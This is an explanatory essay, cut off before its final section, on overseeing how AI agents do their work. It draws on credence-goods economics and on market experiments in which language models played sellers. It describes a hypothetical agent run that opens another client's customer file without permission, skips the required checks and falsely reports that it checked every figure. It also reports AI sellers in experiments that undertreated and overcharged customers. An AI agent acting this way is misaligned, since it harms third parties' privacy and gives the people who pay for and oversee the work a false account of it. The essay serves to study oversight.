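# Overseeing properties of AI agent work that are invisible in the final output

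## Why finished work can hide how it was done

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web browsers, databases and code. Businesses give agents work they would once have given to an assistant or a contractor, such as market research, bookkeeping or fixing software. The person who ordered the work can often judge the result. Judging how the agent produced it is harder, because a correct report can rely on files the agent had no right to open, and its price can include computation that never ran. These are examples of *process properties*, which are facts about how an agent did its work that the finished work may not show, such as the data it accessed, the resources it consumed or the steps it skipped.

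### From instruction to bill

Definitions of an agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, required four features rather than choosing one definition. The system must work with little human oversight. It must pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things on a computer as well as converse, and it must handle loosely worded requests across related tasks. A system with all four features can access or change files and websites that nobody mentioned to it.

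For example, a bicycle maker might want a report on the market for electric cargo bikes. An analyst there, the user, types the request into a service run by a research firm. The research firm is the *deployer*, the organization that puts the agent to work, often for its own users. Its service depends on another company's language model. That company is the *provider*, which runs the model and bills for it.

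The research firm's software combines the analyst's request with the firm's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the text to the model. The model returns more text, which may contain a tool call, such as a request to search a sales database. The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in coding agents, with the full history carried into every round. The loop ends when the model returns a report instead of another tool call. The step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and responses is called the *transcript*, and the analyst may never see it.

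Providers bill for model use in tokens, units of text about a short word long, and charge for the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. Some of the tokens it writes are hidden reasoning, which users pay for but don't see in full. Because the model rereads the whole history in every round, the total it reads grows faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens in total over ten rounds and 171,000 over eighteen, about three times as many. Bai and colleagues found that coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens per task as a model answering a single reasoning problem. Users learn the price only when the task ends, and they pay even if it fails.

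One company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI, for example, supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues describe a business platform where the roles are separate. The company that builds the platform cannot anticipate every use of it, and the deployer cannot inspect the model's behavior. An agent may also touch the data or systems of outside people and companies, who often have not agreed to any of this.

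### Two runs, one report

Suppose the analyst gives three instructions: use only licensed market databases, check every sales figure against a second source, and stay out of customer records. The research firm runs the task twice.

In the *clean run*, the agent searches two licensed databases, compares the figures and writes the report. The bill is $6. In the *rule-breaking run*, the agent finds a customer file that a bicycle retailer, another client of the research firm, has left on a shared drive. It opens the file without permission, works out the sales figures from the names and purchases inside, and checks none of the figures. The bill is $18. The two reports match word for word, including a closing note that the agent checked every figure twice, and all the figures are right.

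Frank (2015), in *Process Values, Perverse Information Impacts and Implications for Animal Products*, argues that process can matter a great deal to buyers even when the end products are physically identical. Frank describes the opposing view, that process is irrelevant to demand if buyers cannot observe it in the final good, as conventional wisdom. The agent example gives a further reason to care about process, since some of the people affected are not buyers. The retailer's customers did not order the report and gain nothing from its accuracy.

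### Data, resources and shortcuts

Opening the customer file wrongs the retailer and the people listed in it, and may put the research firm in breach of contract or privacy law, but it does not directly harm the bicycle maker. Several parties could in principle have noticed, since the computer that stores the file can log each opening, the research firm's software carried out the tool call, and the provider received the file's contents with the next request to the model. The analyst saw only the report. The harm may never surface, and if the customer list leaks a year later, the retailer will struggle to trace the leak to one run among thousands. Website owners face a similar difficulty when agents visit their sites. At the end of 2025, 7 of the 30 agents in the index published stable identifiers that a site could use to recognize them, while 6 identified themselves much as an ordinary Chrome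 browser does.

Excess token use harms whoever pays for it, which is either the research firm or the bicycle maker, depending on their contract. The provider can count the tokens, but its customers mostly see only the count it reports. Unlike the opened file, the loss appears as a number on an invoice, but customers can't tell from the invoice whether that number is wrong.

If an agent's run costs three times as much as another run of the same task, that is weak evidence of a problem. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran five coding tasks 2,700 times in all with the model Kimi K3. The costs of repeat runs under identical settings typically had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, meaning that roughly two thirds of runs should cost between the typical amount divided by 1.34 and the typical amount multiplied by it. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fewer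 than one in a hundred pairs of problem-free runs would differ threefold or more. But raising the model's thinking effort from low to maximum increased the typical cost of a run from about 12 cents to 56 cents. Costs also vary more with other agents. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and thirty times as much in extreme cases. The expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly.

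So the extra $12 may have paid for wasted work, a higher setting, or tokens that never existed, and the report would look the same in each case. The analyst cannot work out the bill from the report's length either. In Smékal's runs, the model's own output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens and 51.1 percent of the cost, a split that depends on the provider's prices. When a provider hides the reasoning, customers cannot count some of the most expensive tokens.

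Shortcuts are different again, because they create a risk of harm that may never occur. Suppose one figure in fifty is wrong before checking, and that errors are independent. A report with twenty figures then has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error, so about two in three unchecked reports have no wrong figures. The other third harm the people who rely on them. Those people may discover their losses when a forecast fails, but by then few will ask whether the agent consulted a second source. The research firm could find out sooner, since a comparison with a second database should appear in the transcript as a tool call. It is harder to confirm a check if the model only reread its own draft.

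Sellers of agent services have a reason to skimp on verification. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) presents an economic model of competing services in which sellers choose which AI model to use and how much effort to spend on verification. Contracts in this setting cannot guarantee that effort, so sellers make it only because they could lose future business. This incentive is weaker when customers cannot tell whether a correct answer was checked or lucky.

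Whether users can see how an agent produced a result depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and 6 showed summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or warned users only when they reached a limit. For many of the business platforms, public documents didn't make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs.

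### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists described this problem long before software agents existed. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, whose quality a buyer can judge before purchase, such as a coat, from *experience goods*, whose quality a buyer can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the standard example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced a part or only charged for it, or whether the old part needed replacing. This is why people are often advised to ask for the old part back. The cargo-bike report has qualities of all three kinds. The analyst can judge its layout from a sample and its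 usefulness by using it, but has to trust the claim that the agent checked every figure.

The term covers two situations, which Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace to largely separate bodies of research. In the first, buyers do not know what they need, as with medical treatment. In the second, quality is hard to judge even after purchase. A shopper may know they want organic food, for example, but be unable to tell whether the farmer supplied it. Agent work involves both. The analyst does not know how many tokens a cargo-bike report requires, and cannot see whether the agent opened the customer file that the analyst knew was off limits.

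Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe a field experiment they ran with colleagues in Athens. Undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides, leaving in threes for the same destination. One behaved like a local, another spoke Greek but claimed not to know the city, and the third said the same in English. All carried GPS loggers. Drivers took longer detours with the two who seemed unfamiliar with the city, and overcharged English speakers on 23 percent of rides, against 6 percent for Greek speakers. A passenger who judged the service only by whether the taxi reached the right address would have noticed neither problem. The researchers found both because they had a record of each route and a published tariff to compare with the fare.

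A stricter class covers properties that even an expert cannot find in the finished product. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2004), in *The Quality of Audits*, call them *Potemkin attributes*, a name that recalls the sham villages of Russian legend. Their earlier German paper on certification, *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (2003), credits the category to Tietzel and Weber (1991) and Spiller (1996). In their scheme, pesticide on an apple is an ordinary credence attribute, because a shopper cannot see it but a laboratory can detect it. How a hen was kept is a Potemkin attribute, because on their account no laboratory test of its egg will reveal it. Usage varies, and their 2005 paper, *Institutional Change in Quality Assurance*, applies both labels to organic farming.

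When a laboratory can test a seller's claims about a product, lying is risky, because one bad result can destroy the value of years of advertising. Jahn and colleagues argue that the risk is minimal for Potemkin attributes, which tests of the end product can't detect. Honest producers, who bear higher costs, may then leave the market. The researchers propose inspecting the whole production process, not just the end product.

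All three differences between the clean run and the rule-breaking run can be Potemkin attributes of the report. An expert could recheck every figure and find it correct without learning whether the agent had checked it, what the agent read or how many tokens it used. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly notes that someone who doubts a coding agent's code can run software to verify it, but that some other properties may be impossible or extremely difficult to verify.

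Unlike egg production, an agent's work passes through computers that can record it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, which human workers do not. The evidence missing from the report may therefore exist on the deployer's or provider's server. Getting it requires trusting whoever holds or inspects it. Jahn and colleagues note that a quality label is itself a Potemkin good for consumers, who can hardly assess the inspection behind it. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the privacy certifier TrustARC claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often made no such checks.

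Proposals for overseeing how AI agents do their work fall into four groups: judging agents by their results and making someone liable for harm, requiring records of what agents do, requiring technical proof that an agent stayed within its limits, and having independent auditors examine how it worked.

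## The economics of services that buyers cannot check

Sellers who know more than their customers do not always have a reason to cheat them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a small mathematical model of sellers such as garages, doctors and taxi drivers to work out when honesty is profitable. Two of its conditions correspond to proposals for overseeing agents. *Liability* means the seller is held responsible if the service fails to solve the buyer's problem, which is the idea behind judging agents by their results. *Verifiability* means the buyer can confirm which service the seller performed, but not whether it was needed. Records, technical proof and independent auditors are all attempts to provide verifiability.

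### Two problems and two jobs

Customers in the model have a problem that is either minor or major, and they do not know which. A simple job fixes only a minor problem, while a thorough job fixes either kind but costs the seller more. Customers know how common major problems are, what each job costs the seller and how much a fix is worth to them.

The seller first posts a price for each of the two jobs. The customer sees both prices and decides whether to come in. The seller then examines the problem, learns which kind it is, recommends a job and bills for it. Without verifiability, the seller may do a different job from the one billed.

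Three of the four combinations of problem and job leave the customer satisfied. A car with a new engine runs whether it needed the engine or only some oil. Customers learn that something went wrong only when a car with a major problem gets the simple job and still doesn't start.

The seller can cheat in three ways. *Undertreatment* means doing less work than the customer needed. *Overtreatment* means doing and billing for more work than the customer needed. *Overcharging* means billing for work that the seller did not do. Undertreatment and overtreatment waste labor and parts. Overcharging at first only moves money from the customer to the seller, but it does wider damage later if people who fear it put off repairs or medical checks.

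Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices alone remove the incentive to cheat under three conditions. Customers must be equally likely to have a major problem and must value a solution equally. They must stay with the seller who made the diagnosis, which is realistic when having one seller do both the diagnosis and the repair saves a lot of work. Finally, either verifiability or liability must hold.

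### What dishonesty costs

Suppose a solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. The simple job costs the seller 2, the thorough job costs 6, and half of all customers need the thorough job. Diagnosis is free. An honest seller solves every problem at an average cost of 4, leaving an average surplus of 6 per customer for the two sides to share.

If neither verifiability nor liability holds, the seller can do the simple job, bill for the thorough one and owe nothing when the repair fails, so the seller always does the simple job. That job solves half the problems, so it is worth 5 on average. It costs 2, so the surplus falls to 3. Customers foresee this and will pay no more than 5.

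The market can also disappear. If nine customers in ten needed the thorough job, the simple job would be worth 1 on average but cost 2, so nobody would trade, even though honest service would yield a surplus of 4.4. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this to the "market for lemons" that George Akerlof described in 1970, in which buyers who cannot judge quality refuse to pay for it.

### Why equal markups keep a seller honest

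When customers can verify which job the seller did but have no claim if it fails, the seller can no longer bill for a thorough job after doing a simple one. The seller can still choose the wrong job, and will choose whichever has the higher markup (price minus cost).

| Posted prices (simple, thorough) | Markups | What the seller does | Average gain to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 3 and 1 | Always the simple job | 0 |
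| 3 and 9 | 1 and 3 | Always the thorough job | 1 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | The job each customer needs | 5 |

The seller gains nothing from doing the wrong job only if the markups on both jobs are equal. Sellers have a reason to set equal markups, because customers can work out the seller's incentives from the price list and adjust how much they are willing to pay. A seller without competitors can earn at most 3 per customer with prices that lead to simple jobs only, 4 with prices that lead to thorough jobs only, and 6 with equal markups. Competition drives the markups to zero, so the 6 per customer goes to the customers instead of the seller.

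This result depends on two fragile assumptions. A seller who earns the same markup on every service has no reason to cheat but also no reason to be careful, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that such an indifferent seller does the right job. They also assume that customers know the seller's costs, which they call a very strong assumption. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of later research, describes a model by Hilger (2016) that drops this second assumption. In that model, some sellers are better at minor problems and others at major ones, and customers cannot tell them apart. Sellers are then no longer fully honest, because one type gains by copying the other's prices.

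Equal markups can also look unfair, since few drivers would accept the same markup on a fuse as on an engine. This is less of a problem when a garage is fully booked, because profit per hour of work then matters most, so an engine can carry a larger markup than a fuse. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore suggest choosing an expert with a long queue.

### What liability leaves open

Suppose instead that customers pay only if the seller solves the problem, but cannot see which job the seller did. The seller stops undertreating, because every major problem needs the thorough job before the customer will pay. The seller also has no reason to overtreat, because that would mean spending 6 instead of 2 when the bill could be the same either way.

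Sellers can still overcharge. If the posted prices are 3 and 7, the seller does the simple job for customers who need only that and bills everyone 7. Customers expect this and look only at the higher price, so sellers end up charging one flat price for both jobs, which is 4 under competition and 10 for a seller with no competitors. The surplus is 6 either way because every customer gets the right job. In this model, sellers who are liable but whose work can't be verified can misstate what they did, but this affects only who gets the surplus.

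*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated such a market with language models as both customers and sellers. Under liability, every customer entered the market, but the sellers overcharged them unless the researchers had given the sellers a dislike of inequality. Laboratory markets with human players also match the theory more closely under liability than under verifiability.

When both conditions hold, overtreatment is the only kind of cheating sellers might still gain from, and they have no incentive to do it if the markup on the simple job is at least as large as on the thorough one. Taxi fares come close to this arrangement. The meter shows the distance, the passenger pays on arrival, and the fixed starting fee makes several short trips more attractive to the driver than one long detour.

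### When customers differ or shop around

A seller with market power can offer different deals to customers with different chances of having a major problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, with verifiability but no liability, low-risk customers pay for an honest diagnosis and get the job they need. High-risk customers get the thorough job at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis, so some of them get work they don't need. Competition between sellers prevents this.

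A different inefficiency arises when customers can easily switch sellers. Under liability alone, a flat price of 4 overcharges people with minor problems to subsidize people with major ones. If each diagnosis costs the customer 1, a rival can offer only simple jobs at a price of 2. Everyone visits the rival first, and the half with major problems then go to a second seller, who charges 6 and must diagnose them again. The average surplus after diagnosis costs drops from 5 to 4.5. With the other numbers unchanged, such specialization can arise whenever a diagnosis costs less than 2. Verifiability prevents it because prices can then follow the cost of each job, which removes the subsidy.

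### What the old part proves

A mechanic provides a form of verifiability by handing back the old part. This makes overcharging harder, and can also expose overtreatment if the customer can see that the part was still sound.

Both uses require the customer to be sure that the old part came from this car and that it is the part on the bill. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that many people could not tell an oil filter from an air filter, or say whether a mechanic had only replaced their brake shoes or had also ground the drums. The old part also doesn't show whether the mechanic fitted the new one properly, or what else the mechanic did with the car.

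*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI companies that choose between a reliable model and a cheaper, faster one. A company with the reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, but only a fraction of users understand it. If reliability is costly enough, both companies sell the cheaper model, even though total welfare would be higher if one of them sold the reliable model. Proof of how an agent worked could fail in the same way if few customers can interpret it.

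An agent's transcript is the closest equivalent to the old part a mechanic returns after a repair. It can show that the agent searched a second database, but software can also write a log entry for a search that never ran, whereas a mechanic needs an actual worn part to hand over. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the possibility that a service records a tool call without contacting the tool.

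### The three frauds in agent work

No source used here applies all three frauds to agents, so the mapping below is an inference. Sun and colleagues come closest by listing ways AI services could inflate bills or cut quality, but they do not use the terms of credence-goods theory, and they describe risks rather than proven cases.

**Overcharging** corresponds to billing for tokens the model never generated. Sun and colleagues distinguish overstating the token count from padding the hidden reasoning with filler. Only the first is overcharging in the strict sense, because the model does generate the filler. Providers have ample room to overstate the count, since hidden reasoning tokens outnumbered answer tokens by between 25 and 46 to one in tests of four OpenAI models then on sale.

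Customers cannot check the token count even when they can see the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model produces the word "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider reports four, the customer pays twice as much for the same word. The paper proves that, to remove the incentive to overreport, a provider must charge in proportion to the number of characters. This works somewhat like the flat price under liability, since the bill no longer depends on a fact that only the seller knows. But customers can count characters only in text they can see, so charging by character does not solve the problem of hidden reasoning.

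**Overtreatment** corresponds to needless computation. The tokens are real, so an accurate meter would not reveal the problem. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that can answer a set of questions with 70 percent accuracy using little computation, at a cost of 25 cents, or with 90 percent accuracy using a lot, at a cost of $1. The provider charges 25 percent more than its costs, and a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

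The extra computation is wasteful because it costs the provider 75 cents and is worth only 40 cents to the customer. But it raises the provider's profit from about 6 cents to 25 cents, and the provider can sell it because the only competitor in the example is worse value in either case. This is the unequal-markup problem from the garage. A percentage margin, or a fixed profit on each token, earns the provider more whenever the model does more work. The waste doesn't depend on secrecy, since the customers know each provider's average accuracy and price. In experiments with open models, the measured inefficiency was as high as 19 percent.

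The incentive may be stronger when the person who orders the work does not pay for it, as is common inside companies. In a field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report, computer repair shops charged over 80 percent more when they learned that an insurer would cover the bill. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours.

**Undertreatment** corresponds to skipping checks, or to using a cheaper AI model or tool than the customer was promised. The comparison with a garage is less exact here. In the economic model, undertreatment always leaves the problem unsolved, and the customer notices. But a report with no checks is often correct anyway. If it is correct, the customer's problem is solved, and a seller who billed for the checks has overcharged. If a figure is wrong, skipping the checks was undertreatment. The customer can't tell whether the seller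 overcharged, undertreated, or did neither.

A provider can combine these practices. Sun and colleagues calculate the gain as the charge for the billed quantity at the promised quality, minus the cost of the actual quantity at the delivered quality. Suppose a provider bills for 3 million tokens at $4 per million, but runs only 2 million on a cheaper model that costs $1 per million. The customer pays $12 for $2 of computation. Of the $10 difference, $4 comes from overstating the token count and $6 from using the cheaper model.

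The garage model has one seller, while agent work often has two with opposite incentives. A provider that charges by the token earns more when the agent does more work, but a research firm that sells reports at a fixed price pays for those tokens and earns more when the agent does less. The bicycle maker in the earlier example could face skipped checks from the research firm, while the research firm faces inflated bills from the provider. An agent may also do unnecessary work or skip checks because of its training, without anyone intending it. This harms the customer just as much, and the company that profits has less reason to correct the problem.

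### Splitting diagnosis from treatment

One remedy, which Darby and Karni suggested in 1973, is to have one expert decide what a customer needs and another sell it. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies for this reason. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect the split to work where diagnosis and treatment are easy to separate, as with prescription drugs. It works less well in surgery or car repair, where the second expert has to open up the patient or the gearbox again.

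Bester and Dahm (2018), whose model Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarize, found that separating diagnosis from treatment can help even when diagnosis takes effort that the customer cannot see. If the customer reports that a cheap treatment failed, the diagnosing expert receives less and the treating expert more, which gives the diagnosing expert a reason to be careful. The customer pays the same total either way, so they have no reason to lie about the outcome.

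The one experiment in the review that tests separation directly found a smaller benefit. In Greiner and colleagues (2017), where participants played doctors and patients, separation reduced overtreatment by 26 percent but increased undertreatment by 19 percent. The overall efficiency gain of 5 percent was not statistically significant.

AI providers often both decide how much work a task needs and sell that work. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, adjusted the depth of its reasoning to each request, so the company that sold the tokens also decided how many a request needed. A deployer could separate the roles by setting the level of effort itself or asking an outside firm to do so. However, how hard a task is often becomes clear only once the agent is working on it. A limit set in advance would prevent some waste but would probably also cut off some necessary work. Greiner and colleagues observed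 this trade-off.

### Reputation and second opinions

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer find no consistent evidence that sellers behave better when they want repeat business. Schneider (2012) took a car to garages, posing at some as a newcomer looking for a regular garage and at others as someone about to leave town. Mechanics did unnecessary work and missed necessary work about equally often in both cases. But they charged the prospective regular customer 37 percent less for the diagnosis, a part of the service that customers can easily compare.

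Concern for reputation can even make service worse. A mechanic who has just replaced two engines, both for good reason, may refuse to replace a third that also needs it, to avoid becoming known as someone who always replaces engines. Similarly, if customers judged an agent service by its average cost, it might skip expensive checks on the tasks that needed them.

The evidence on second opinions is also mixed. In a laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues (2016), access to second opinions reduced overtreatment, but it made the market more efficient only when they were cheap. In a Swiss field experiment, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. The rate was 27 percent when the patient mentioned that other dentists would also look at the X-ray and 29 percent otherwise, a difference that could easily be chance. Some theorists have found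 that experts may give deliberately uninformative diagnoses to stop customers from taking the advice to a cheaper seller.

Letting the second expert see what the first one found may help. *Doing Less for More* (2025) models customers who search among sellers and finds that access to their diagnosis histories can reduce undertreatment. The equivalent for agents would be to give a second provider the first one's transcript. Without it, the buyer pays for a second report and still can't see what the first agent did.

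### Where the model stops

Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that their model makes many simplifications, such as assuming only two kinds of problem and a diagnosis that is always right. The most important assumption for agents is that customers can see whether the seller solved their problem. A driver can check a repair by starting the car, but an analyst may never notice a wrong sales figure in an agent's work. Even a visible failure can have an unclear cause. They note that a repaired car may break down months later for unrelated reasons, and that a long guarantee gives the owner less reason to look after the car.

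The model also does not cover instructions that concern only the process, such as the analyst's order to stay out of customer records. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer class comparable properties, such as whether food is organic, separately as *label credence goods*. Liability for failed results does not help with these goods because no failure appears, and a second opinion has no obvious role because the buyer needs no diagnosis. Researchers who study them look instead at certified labels, minimum standards, industry bodies and activists who publish information.

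The model also counts only the buyer's and seller's gains and losses. Suppose the cargo-bike report is worth 10 to the bicycle maker and costs 6 to produce from licensed databases, but only 2 if the agent copies from the retailer's customer file. Copying raises the buyer and seller's joint gain from 4 to 8. If the retailer and its customers lose 5, society's total gain is only 3, which is less than the 4 from using the licensed databases. The model would still rank the copied report as more efficient. Competition could make this worse by passing the savings on to buyers, giving them a reason not to ask how the agent got its figures.

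Tax evasion is similar because the buyer and seller often have to agree to it and the cost falls on others. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment they ran with Matthias Sutter in which markets worked considerably worse when at least one side was willing to evade tax. One possible reason is that buyers think a seller who cheats the tax office might cheat them too. The bicycle maker could likewise reason that a research firm that lets its agent read one client's files may let it read another's. But this worry can restrain the research firm only if its clients find out, and a rule that makes the seller answer to the buyer gives the retailer no claim.

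## The case for judging results and holding someone liable

The simplest way to oversee an agent is to check what it delivers rather than how it works, and to make someone pay if the work causes harm. On this view, the analyst should ask the research firm for correct sales figures and for compensation if they are wrong, and should let the firm choose its databases and checks.

One reason to judge results is that checking them often takes much less time than reviewing the work behind them. A programmer can run an agent's code against a set of tests in seconds, while reading the transcript could take hours. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread because people can check the results in seconds.

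Rules about process can also stop firms from improving their methods. The analyst told the agent to check every figure against a second source. If both databases copy from the same trade association, that check won't catch the association's errors, and comparing the figures with import records would catch more. If a regulator wrote the two-source rule into law, firms would have to keep paying for the weaker check until someone amended it, whereas a firm that was simply liable for its errors could switch to a better check the same day.

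Liability also gives the seller a reason to check its own work, even when nobody is supervising it. Suppose a faulty report costs the bicycle maker $300, and one unchecked report in three is faulty. A research firm that has to cover the loss expects to pay about $100 per unchecked report, so it will spend $5 on a check that removes the errors.

### Liability and verifiability in the laboratory

In 2011 Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published an experiment with 936 students that compared the effects of liability and verifiability. They turned the garage model into a computer game with the same numbers as the worked example above. A solved problem was worth 10 points, the simple job cost 2, and the thorough job cost 6.

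Students played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6 points. The researchers paid out the points in cash, about €14 per person.

The experiment switched four conditions on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market. With liability, the software stopped sellers from giving the simple job to a customer with a major problem. With verifiability, sellers had to charge the price of the job they had done. With reputation, customers could recognize sellers they had met before. With competition, customers could choose among all four sellers; otherwise, the software paired them with one at random.

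The theory predicted that without competition, nobody would trade if both rules were missing, and that either rule alone would secure all the possible gains from trade. The table shows each market's efficiency, the share of those gains it achieved.

| Rule | Random pairs | Random pairs with reputation | Competition | Competition with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
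| Verifiability only | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Liability only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Liability worked largely as predicted. In the random pairs, the share of customers who bought rose from 45 to 82 percent under liability. The average price they paid also rose, from 7.08 to 7.77, but customers were still better off. Without liability, they earned about 1 point per round, less than they would have received by staying out of the market.

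Verifiability alone made no significant difference in the random pairs. Sellers undertreated 60 percent of customers with major problems when the job was verifiable, and 53 percent when neither rule applied. The theory relies on equal markups to keep sellers honest, but sellers posted prices with equal markups only about 4 percent of the time. The prices they posted most often were 6 for the simple job and 8 for the thorough one. These prices split the gains evenly if the seller is honest, but the seller earns 4 from the simple job and only 2 from the thorough one.

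Even when both jobs carried the same markup, sellers overtreated 40 percent of customers with minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either job, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the simple job and 2 from the thorough one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the customer can equalize their gains by doing the unnecessary thorough job, without earning any less. The three researchers concluded that asking a mechanic for the old parts cannot be an effective remedy, and noted the irony that Dulleck and Kerschbamer had suggested it in 2006.

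That conclusion seems too harsh for competitive markets, which are more like the market for agent services than random pairings of customers and sellers are. When customers could choose among sellers, verifiability raised efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34. When customers could also recognize sellers, it raised efficiency from 0.14 to 0.46. Liability still did more than twice as well as verifiability.

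The game also enforced liability perfectly. Because the software made undertreatment impossible, customers never had to notice a fault, prove it or go to court. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose in real markets. A court may be unable to establish whether a patient is still in pain, for example, and a bad outcome may be partly the customer's fault. The experiment therefore measures what liability could achieve if enforcement never failed.

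### Language models as sellers and customers

Alexander Erlei ran single-round versions of the same game for *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*. In the all-AI markets mentioned earlier, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet played every role, customers bought only when sellers were liable, whatever goal Erlei gave the sellers, including fairness.

Markets with human customers worked worse with AI sellers than with human sellers unless liability applied, but they did not collapse. The sellers in the second row had instructions to maximize their own earnings.

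| Sellers and customers | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sellers, human customers | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| AI sellers, human customers | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2011. Erlei's measure includes the income people receive for staying out of the market, so a market with no trade still scores about 0.27.

Even when nothing forced human sellers to be honest, only 15 to 20 percent overcharged. The AI sellers did the simple job whenever the rules allowed it. Customers seem to have expected this. With no rule, 44 to 50 percent bought from AI sellers, compared with 66 percent from human sellers.

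Erlei also gave some AI sellers 300 records of decisions from the human market. Under verifiability, these sellers posted equal markups, and 67 percent of customers bought from them, about the same share as bought from human sellers. The AI sellers then gave every customer the simple job, and efficiency reached only 0.43. Customers had taken the posted prices as a sign of honesty, which they were for most human sellers.

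In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran 600 single-round markets with the newer model GPT-5.1 in every role. They gave the sellers one of three goals or none. The table shows the percentage of customers who bought.

| Seller's goal | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Own earnings | 0 | 0 | 100 |
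| Fairness | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Joint earnings of seller and customer | Almost 100 | 100 | 100 |

High participation did not always mean good service. Under verifiability, the sellers with no stated goal attracted every customer but widely cheated them.

Erlei and Meub then let the agents trade for 16 rounds. They left out liability because it had already solved the problem in a single round. Falling prices drew most customers into the market, but AI sellers with a selfish goal or no goal undertreated at least 87 percent of customers with major problems. Human sellers in the corresponding 2011 markets undertreated between 36 and 73 percent. AI sellers with either of the other two goals undertreated at most 13 percent.

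Erlei and Meub also report that verifiability cut efficiency from 0.47 to 0.09 when sellers had no stated goal and customers could not recognize them. Verifiability itself probably explains little of that drop, because these sellers did the simple job almost every time with or without it. The published prices and profits imply that about 63 percent of buyers had their problem solved without verifiability and 40 percent with it, most likely because customers happened to draw more minor problems in the market without it. The undertreatment rates are better evidence, and they show that verifiability did not make these sellers more honest.

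In the 16-round markets, the seller's instructions mattered far more than whether its work was verifiable. This is a problem for judging agents by results alone, because an agent's instructions are part of its process. In another of Erlei's experiments, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. When customers could see that goal, efficiency reached 0.74 without any rule, compared with 0.51 or 0.52 when Erlei hid the goal or fixed it at self-interest. Disclosure achieved much of what liability does, but customers in the experiment had no reason to doubt what they saw, whereas a real seller could disclose one goal and use another.

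### Charging for what the buyer can see

Buyers can apply the same approach to the bill. If a provider charges only for things its customers can count, such as characters, customers don't need to see the computation. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove in a few steps that charging by the character is the only way to remove the incentive to misreport tokens.

They assume that each token has a price, that the bill is the sum of those prices, and that the provider can report any division of the text into tokens. If two divisions cost different amounts, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, every division of a text must cost the same. One possible division treats each character as a separate token, so the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters cost the same, the word "Damascus" is billed as eight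 characters, whichever tokens the model used to produce it.

A provider can switch to this system and keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $4 per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the new price is $1 per million characters. Profits on individual answers then vary. In a test with a small Llama model, a provider with a 20 percent margin under token pricing would still have made money on about 92 percent of answers. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers to non-English prompts.

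Competition does not solve the problem under token pricing and may make it worse. A dishonest provider could advertise half the usual price per token, report twice as many tokens as it used and take customers from honest rivals. Charging by the character prevents this, but providers could still earn more by making their models wordier. Customers can at least see the extra words, which is not true of hidden reasoning.

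### Selling a guarantee with the work

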